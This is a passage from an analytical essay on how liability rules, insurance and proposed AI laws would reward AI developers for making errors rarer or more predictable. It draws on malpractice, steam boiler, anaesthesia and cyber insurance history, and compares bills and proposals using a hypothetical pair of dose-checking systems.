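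The result for pilots supports the worry that customers will ignore System A's flags if its developer pays for every error. But exempting the developer might not make hospitals careful. Pilots who lose the right to sue still have their own lives to protect, whereas a hospital's errors mostly hurt its patients. The exemption would give the hospital no new financial reason to review anything unless the hospital became liable in the developer's place.

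### Malpractice reform

Research on doctors offers some evidence that less liability means more injuries. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas limited what malpractice victims could recover for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that such caps were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier version for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, reports that a broad range of injuries rose by 10–15% compared with 26 states that adopted no caps in that period, but deaths did not noticeably rise. The figures come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in the five states could have caused the increase.

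Engstrom found the result somewhat surprising because malpractice law gives doctors a weak financial incentive. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims wins nothing, so fewer than 2% of victims are paid. Insurers also rarely charge doctors more for having a bad record.

Most other studies found no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors who face more liability provide better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect, because it grouped subtle legal changes with very different measures of liability, such as premiums.

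The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), draws on more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally did not harm patients. A state hospital association, whose members benefit from such caps, funded the work. Courtemanche and Garuccio count Zabinski and Black's result as an exception, along with a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. They also note that a study may fail to detect an effect because its estimates are too imprecise.

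The evidence that larger payouts make doctors safer is therefore weak. It is even less informative about predictable errors, because these studies count injuries and don't examine whether hospitals learned which patients were most at risk.

### Steam boilers

Steam boilers are insurers' best claim to have made a random failure predictable. Munich Re, which owns the American insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, says in a company history that a boiler exploded almost every four days in the 1850s, and that most people dismissed the explosions as "acts of god". In Britain, coroners' juries nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that people took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect" (quoted in Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

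Boiler explosions seemed random mainly because nobody competent had examined the boilers. Many were badly built, and many operators did not understand them. Some workers put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and one factory left a 12-year-old boy in charge.

Boiler inspection started before boiler insurance. In the mid-1850s, the Manchester Steam Users' Association began sending engineers to inspect its members' boilers. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that the association did not at first cover losses from explosions. Another British company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and Hartford Steam Boiler brought the combination to the United States in 1866.

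Fitch, writing for the industry fifty years later, reports that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, including 1,489 overloaded safety valves, and judged 22,077 of the total dangerous. Owners could then repair defects such as corroded plates or faulty gauges before they caused a fatal accident.

Premiums seem to have mattered much less. Hartford at first charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured, depending on steam pressure, which gave owners a small reason to keep the pressure down. By the early 1880s, pressure no longer affected the price much. Insurers kept charging a percentage of the sum insured until 1913, although they had long known this was a poor method.

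It is harder to show that insurance reduced explosions. Bartrip gives these British figures:

| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Boiler explosions nearly doubled in the decade after insurers entered the market, but factories were also installing many more boilers and record-keeping had improved, so the increase doesn't show that inspection failed. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of the same type and age. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful owners were probably more likely to pay for inspection.

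Fitch says experience showed that inspection reduced insurers' losses, which is plausible, but he was promoting the business. One of his examples suggests that insurance wasn't essential. Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, and their explosions became noticeably less frequent after federal regulators took control of their design and inspection. Most likely, inspection prevented explosions and insurance was one good way to pay for inspections.

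To inspect an AI system such as the dose-checker, its engineers would have to look for a pattern across many errors, because it has no cracked plate or blocked valve to find.

### Anaesthesia claims

In the Closed Claims Project, which began in the mid-1980s, malpractice insurers let anaesthetists read the files of closed claims to look for common causes of harm. One hospital might have a single disaster in many years, but the pooled files contained hundreds. In many of the worst cases, nobody noticed in time that the patient was not getting enough oxygen, which was a strong argument for monitors that would sound an alarm.

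Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities" and made insurance easier to get. The evidence supports little more than "helped", because hospitals were buying the new monitors during the same years, training and drugs were improving, and no comparable group of anaesthetists went without the project's findings. Claims files can reveal a pattern but not an error rate, because they leave out patients who never sued and the millions of operations that went well.

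The insurers mainly contributed information. Doctors found the patterns in it, which were then applied through professional standards and equipment. This didn't require anyone to set a premium for each anaesthetist. Similarly, the panel that studied the Björk-Shiley heart valve identified high-risk patients without pricing anything.

This model is more promising for the dose-checker than boiler inspection. A thousand hospitals would have about 100 lethal errors a year, which could be enough to show that most of the patients who died were taking ten or more medicines. But the pool would contain only errors that led to claims. If only 2% did, it would grow by two files a year, and finding the pattern could take decades. Hospitals would do much better to pool every error they noticed, whether or not anyone sued.

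### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have had plenty of claims to learn from since the 1990s, but there is little good evidence that they have made their clients more secure. One reason is that they often don't find out why an attack succeeded. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) that after a breach, a lawyer typically takes charge and hires the technical investigators, so that the company can argue that their findings are confidential legal advice. To protect that confidentiality, the lawyer may tell the investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements.

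This makes sense for a company that expects to be sued. But the insurer pays the claim without learning much that could protect its other clients, and even the company's own security staff may not see the findings. Trout cites this research as evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability rather than prevent harm.

In anaesthesia, malpractice insurers shared files after the disputes were over, when the contents could do the doctors little further damage. Cyber investigators, by contrast, work while lawsuits are still a threat, and secrecy at that stage can mean that nobody ever writes a useful report.

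Trout and colleagues want insurers to avoid repeating this with AI. They propose a shared incident database, similar to one that cyber insurers have set up, and suggest that insurers could refuse to settle a major claim without a structured report on what went wrong. Clients' lawyers would probably resist this, because victims might obtain the report. Trout and colleagues also recommend an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation incidents, which would avoid some of that conflict.

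### When insurers can act as regulators

Insurance improves safety only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect and sets out two conditions for it.

First, companies must be taking too little care for a reason an insurer can correct, since an insurer could not improve a market that already worked perfectly. A company may have too little money to pay for the harm it could cause, its founders may be overconfident, or competitors may be able to copy its safety research for free.

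Second, the insurer must be able and willing to act, which depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organised. Trout's example of success is car insurance, where a few large insurers could agree to fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. It would have been practically impossible for hundreds of millions of drivers to do this.

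In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful about insurers as regulators. Trout summarises the sceptics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information, and doesn't deny these failures. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm but disagree about how often.

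Trout expects insurers to do the most good with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, such as a nuclear meltdown. He sees little room for improvement where a product hurts its own buyer, since buyers can avoid unsafe products. His examples of small, frequent product accidents include a customer who suffers minor harm from an AI model's faulty advice. By this reasoning, insurance is poorly suited to regulating everyday AI errors.

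That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a system like the dose-checker. The hospital buys it, but the patient, who never chose it, suffers the harm. Market pressure also works badly when buyers can't see how safe a product is, as Trout acknowledges, and hospitals can't easily see where a system's errors occur. An insurer that tested for this could give hospitals that information.

Whether an insurer would pay for the tests depends largely on its market share. A strictly liable deployer with a tenth of System B's cases had too little to gain to fund the $500,000 study of the system's errors by itself. If insurers covered all the deployers' losses and paid for the reviews, an insurer would need about 23% of the market to break even on the study, unless other insurers agreed to split the cost.

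When a product changes quickly, an insurer needs a larger market share to justify paying for the study alone. Boilers corroded in much the same way for decades, so a lesson from one explosion stayed useful. If the developer replaced System B after four months and the old pattern no longer applied, the study would save insurers across the whole market about $717,000 after the cost of reviews, instead of $2.15 million. An insurer would then need about 70% of the market.

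Insurers also need to know that losses are happening, and an exploding boiler is easier to notice than a wrong dose. And the law has to make their clients pay for the errors. Trout argues that insurers regulate best under no-fault rules, which leave less for lawyers to dispute. If courts applied a negligence rule and judged System B's deployer by what it knew, its insurer would have no damages to reduce, and so no reason to pay for the study.

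## Proposals for AI liability and what each would reward

Most proposals to reform AI liability aim to compensate victims or prevent disasters, but they would also, often unintentionally, affect whether a developer builds System A or System B. System A makes twice as many errors as System B but costs society less than a quarter as much if reviewers check the cases it flags. A good rule would therefore make System A more profitable to build.

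### Strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for the most advanced AI. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares developing such systems to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where strict liability already applies.

Under such a rule, System A's developer would pay less than System B's only if customers reviewed more than about 56% of the flagged cases.

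To deter harm too large for any company to pay for, Weil would also have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes minor harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, calls these "near-miss" cases.

Suppose a certain kind of small accident happens 1,000 times for every $200 billion catastrophe. Adding $200 million of punitive damages to each small accident would make developers pay, on average, for the whole catastrophe. But nobody knows the real ratio. If it is 10,000 to one, the damages should be $20 million per accident. A developer could also avoid the damages by preventing only the small accidents, which would leave the catastrophe just as likely.

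Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil admits that dropping this requirement and counting harm that never happened are "big asks" of judges, and thinks legislation is the more likely route. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses laws that would require insurance for advanced AI and put part of the punitive damages into a safety fund. Writing for LawAI, Weil concedes that liability works badly against catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

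Punitive damages of this kind would not affect the choice between System A and System B, because none of their $50,000 errors comes close to a catastrophe. A developer whose system could cause a catastrophe would have a strong reason to detect near misses.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can reward developers for making harm untraceable. If a criminal uses an AI model in a cyberattack and the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer's logs may record it. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Negligence, unlike strict liability, partly offsets this advantage of publishing, because a careless decision to publish can itself make the developer liable.

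### Rhode Island's human standard

Rhode Island legislators have tried to pass a form of strict liability for AI developers. Weil called the 2025 version "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in a Rhode Island General Assembly press release. The next version, *H 8052* (2026), would make a developer pay for an injury, however careful it had been, if its AI system did something that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal if an adult human did it.

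The family in the dose case would have a good claim, because a pharmacist who approved a lethal order would probably be negligent. The family wouldn't have to find anything the developer did wrong.

The developer would have two defences. One is that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The other is that the error was a "capabilities failure", meaning that the system performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. For example, an AI tool might miss a disease that no doctor could have seen.

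The effect on System A and System B depends on how courts apply the human standard. If they ask whether a careful person would have made the particular error, the developer will often have to pay. If they look at the system's whole record, the defence could favour System B. Suppose careful people make 75 errors in 100,000 cases. System B makes 50 and meets the standard, so its developer pays nothing. System A makes 100 and fails, even though only ten get past the reviewers. A court could count only those ten, but then both developers would escape liability and neither would gain from reducing errors further.

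The bill also excludes cases where the AI's conduct resulted from a user's negligence. System A's developer would argue that this covers flagged cases that nobody reviewed. Read literally, though, the exclusion applies only if the user's negligence caused the AI to err, and skipping a review doesn't cause the error.

The 2026 bill would have left some victims worse off than they are now, because its two defences defeat every claim, including ordinary negligence. A developer that carelessly skipped its testing would owe nothing if its system still met the human standard. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the same defences defeated only the new strict liability claim.

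TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, opposed the bill and argued that liability without regard to care removes the incentive to invest in safety. That is mostly wrong, since a strictly liable developer saves money whenever it prevents an accident. More convincingly, TechNet objected that nobody knows what the human standard of care is for a general-purpose model. It also warned that developers would struggle to insure against such open-ended liability.

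A House committee held the bill for further study in March 2026, according to BillTrack50. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed that year.

### Making fault easier to prove

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was milder. It kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered developers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Once a victim had shown fault, a court could have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output, if that was reasonably likely.

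The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. It left open whether to propose something else. The new product liability directive contains similar rules on disclosure and presumptions, but they concern defects rather than fault.

The proposal would have done little for System B's victims, who would still have had to show that somebody was careless. It would have made it easier to sue a deployer that ignored System A's flags. It could therefore have made a system without flags slightly more attractive, except where the victims could blame the developer for not testing it.

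American courts sometimes ease proof of causation in a similar way. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This would help the victim of a developer that carelessly skipped testing, but again only after the victim had proved carelessness.

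*Acting with AI* explains that under a California law, AB 316, companies that develop, modify or use an AI system can't escape liability just by arguing that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, a federal bill that would treat AI systems as products. It would let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. They could recover for financial losses and emotional distress as well as physical injury.

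The bill's definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer couldn't argue that a strange behaviour fell outside the design because nobody had planned it. To prove that a design was defective, a victim would usually have to propose a reasonable alternative, and System B's victims could point to System A. That would give System B's developer a good reason to add flags.

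Another part of the bill works against System A. A court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Deployers decide whether anybody reviews the flagged cases, so this rule could remove much of their reason to have those cases reviewed. System A's developer could make review part of the product's intended use, and then argue that a customer who deliberately skipped it had misused the product. Victims might still be able to sue the deployer for negligence in a state court, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

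The bill leaves unclear how strict its strict liability would be. The alternative-design requirement and the rule that lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself both belong to the claim for careless design. For the strict liability claim, the victim must show a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", which the bill doesn't define. A court could decide that a single wrong output meets this standard, or that a sound system with a low error rate has no defect.

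The National Law Review objects that the bill would cover harm done before it became law if the victim sued afterwards. This may be unfair to developers, and it can't improve choices they have already made. By mid-2026 the bill hadn't left the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

### Safe harbours and federal preemption

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a standard set in advance. Under California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. As first proposed, a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

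Allen also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risk. Their main purpose would be to give insurers information they can't get themselves. Allen suggests a federal scheme modelled on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology.

Under a safe harbour, developers would aim for whatever the certifiers measured. System B would be certified more easily than System A if certifiers looked at error rates, but System A would have the advantage if they checked how many errors fell among flagged cases and whether customers reviewed those cases. Either way, victims would bear the loss from the remaining errors, and a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for further patterns. Premarket approval has a similar effect on makers of medical devices. Certifiers would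 also have a conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them, because a strict certifier could lose business.

Congress could still override state laws on AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the preemption would cover state laws on AI development and that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

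The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Only one of the selected bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) had become law by August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

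### Penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests using extra damages to counter a developer's reasons for staying ignorant. He lists several measures that legislatures could consider:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay more than the victim's loss if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
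- After certain catastrophes, the company's directors and officers would be personally liable if it had hired no such experts.
- After such a catastrophe, the company would face penalties if it had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

The second measure rewards a developer for investigating, even if it finds nothing. Suppose System B's developer is strictly liable, and the extra damages double what it owes if it never investigated. Hiring investigators would then save it $2.5 million a year, whether or not they found a pattern. The engineers who spent weeks on the dose case and found no cause would also have saved their employer money if they had been independent and had done the work before the patient died. However, a developer could hire undemanding investigators, and a court would have to decide whether they had looked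 hard enough.

These penalties apply only after the victim wins. Under a negligence rule, System B's victims will usually lose, so the penalties would rarely apply unless courts treated the failure to investigate as negligent in itself.

Ramakrishnan limits the fourth measure to catastrophes. If legislators extended it to ordinary injuries, it would directly reward building System A, because the first developer to offer useful flags would expose its competitors to extra damages until they offered them too.

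Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties could replace the independent checks he wants on developers' investigations. He also points out that a developer facing ruin from one accident may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Governments could also make the search cheaper. Allen proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. Allen considers it the cheapest of four recommendations and the one the others depend on. If pooled reports cut the cost of studying System B's errors from $500,000 to $200,000, even a strictly liable deployer with a tenth of the cases would gain by paying for the whole study itself.

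California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The law targets catastrophic risks, so it is unlikely to apply to a single lethal drug order.

### Funds that pay without fault

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) claims that the law can't assign responsibility for some AI failures because nobody could have foreseen them. It proposes guarantee funds, like those that repay depositors when a bank fails, with at least part of the money coming from the AI industry. Membership would probably be compulsory, since otherwise the least reliable developers would be the keenest to join. A fund would also pay where a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive.

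Whether the funds favour System A would depend on how they charge their members. Suppose one fund covers only the developers of System A and System B, and pays for errors that nobody could have identified beforehand. If somebody ignored a flag, the victim would sue for negligence instead. The fund would pay $3 million a year in total for System A's ten unflagged errors and all 50 of System B's errors.

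| How the fund charges | System A's developer | System B's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Contributions based on each developer's claims | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |

With equal contributions, System A's developer pays $1 million a year towards its competitor's errors. Worse, a company whose errors become predictable must itself pay for any caused by its carelessness, while the fund pays for errors that stay unpredictable. Basing contributions on claims would correct this. Erdélyi and Erdélyi recognise that guarantee funds can encourage carelessness and note that contributors typically see risk-based charges as fair, but they leave much of the design open.

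The legal scholar Tracy Pearl has proposed a fund for victims of self-driving cars, financed by a tax on sales. Manufacturers could join only if they shared data and took part in programmes to improve their designs. The shared data would help to reveal patterns even if every manufacturer paid the same tax per car.

For foreseeable harm, Erdélyi and Erdélyi would change Learned Hand's test by adding the social benefit of AI, *U*, to the cost of the precaution. A company would then be negligent only if

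*P* × *L* > *B* + *U*.

This would weaken the incentive to act on a known pattern. In the dose case, the targeted pharmacist check costs $150,000 and prevents $800,000 of harm. But if the system does $10 million of good a year, a hospital that skipped the check would no longer be negligent, even though adding the check would not reduce that benefit.

### Insuring people who take legal advice from AI

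*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) begins with a question of fairness. An AI legal adviser may help nearly all of its users, while a few lose their cases because of its errors. The provider and most users benefit, and those few bear all the harm. They often can't afford a lawyer, which is why they used the software.

Under the proposal, providers would buy insurance, and a user harmed by bad advice would claim directly from the insurer without going to court. For example, if an error caused a user's $5,000 small claim to be dismissed, the insurer might pay the user in full and charge the provider a $1,000 deductible. The insurer would monitor the service and set premiums according to its accuracy.

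Sharing the losses could cost each person little. If System B gave legal advice to 100,000 people a year and each of its 50 errors cost $5,000, an extra $2.50 per person would cover the losses, before expenses.

Premiums tied to accuracy would favour System B, and here that may be the right result. In one example, Amir and colleagues give $500 as the price of ordinary legal advice. Paying a lawyer that much to review a $5,000 case makes sense only if the chance of an error is above 10%. In System A's flagged cases it is 4.5%, so they aren't worth reviewing, and the system with fewer errors is better. A more precise flag would still be valuable, because if the provider could narrow the 2,000 cases to 200 without losing any of the errors, the chance would be 45%. To reward that precision, insurers would have to base premiums on the losses they pay rather than on raw error rates.

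The proposal is weakest for errors that are hard to recognise. Amir and colleagues suggest that insurers begin with clear mistakes, such as missed filing deadlines, and cover strategic advice and legal analysis later. People who received subtly bad advice would therefore wait longest for cover. Amir and colleagues leave open whether the law should require the insurance. Providers might instead buy it to attract customers, particularly if they had to disclose whether they were insured, as lawyers must in many American states.

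### Compulsory insurance

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms. The main advantage is that companies could no longer ignore losses larger than their assets. A strictly liable deployer worth $1 million could then save $1.9 million a year by choosing System A, instead of $400,000, provided the insurer checked the reviews and set the premium accordingly.

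States have required such insurance before. Allen notes that Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927 and that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But a mandate works only if insurers sell the cover. Specialist AI policies have limits of at most $25–50 million, and even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. A law that required more than insurers would sell would in effect ban the activity, while one that accepted policies excluding AI would leave AI errors uninsured.

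Allen wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once. It would resemble the arrangement for nuclear power, in which private insurance pays first. This could persuade insurers to offer more cover for losses from faulty model updates. But if taxpayers covered the largest losses without charging for it, insurers would have less reason to demand that developers test their updates.

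Abraham and Sharkey expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable. Courts might then hesitate to impose liability that nobody can insure, and insurers might hesitate to offer cover until they know how courts will rule.

### The proposals compared

In the table, an unforecastable error is one that nobody could have picked out beforehand, like all of System B's.

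| Proposal | Who pays for an unforecastable error | Reward for rarity | Reward for predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | Developer | Strong | Strong, but only if customers review flagged cases |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Developer, if a catastrophe could easily have followed | Strong for near misses | Only if it helps prevent near misses |
| Rhode Island's H 8052 | Developer, or the victim if the system met the human standard | Strong up to the human standard, then none | Uncertain |
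| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Victim, unless somebody was at fault | Weak | None, or slightly negative |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer if the product is defective, otherwise the victim | Moderate | Strong if courts accept System A as a better design |
| Safe harbour | Victim, once the developer has a certificate | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the certifier |
| Extra damages for not investigating | Same as under the existing rule, with more to pay if the developer didn't look | Little change | Rewards looking, even if nothing turns up |
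| Fund with equal contributions | All developers | Almost none | Negative |
| Fund with contributions based on claims | Mostly the developer responsible | Strong | Strong |
| Insurance for AI legal services | Insurer, with a deductible for the provider | Strong | Weak, unless premiums follow losses |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, if the client is liable | Strong if premiums follow losses | Strong if the insurer also checks the reviews |
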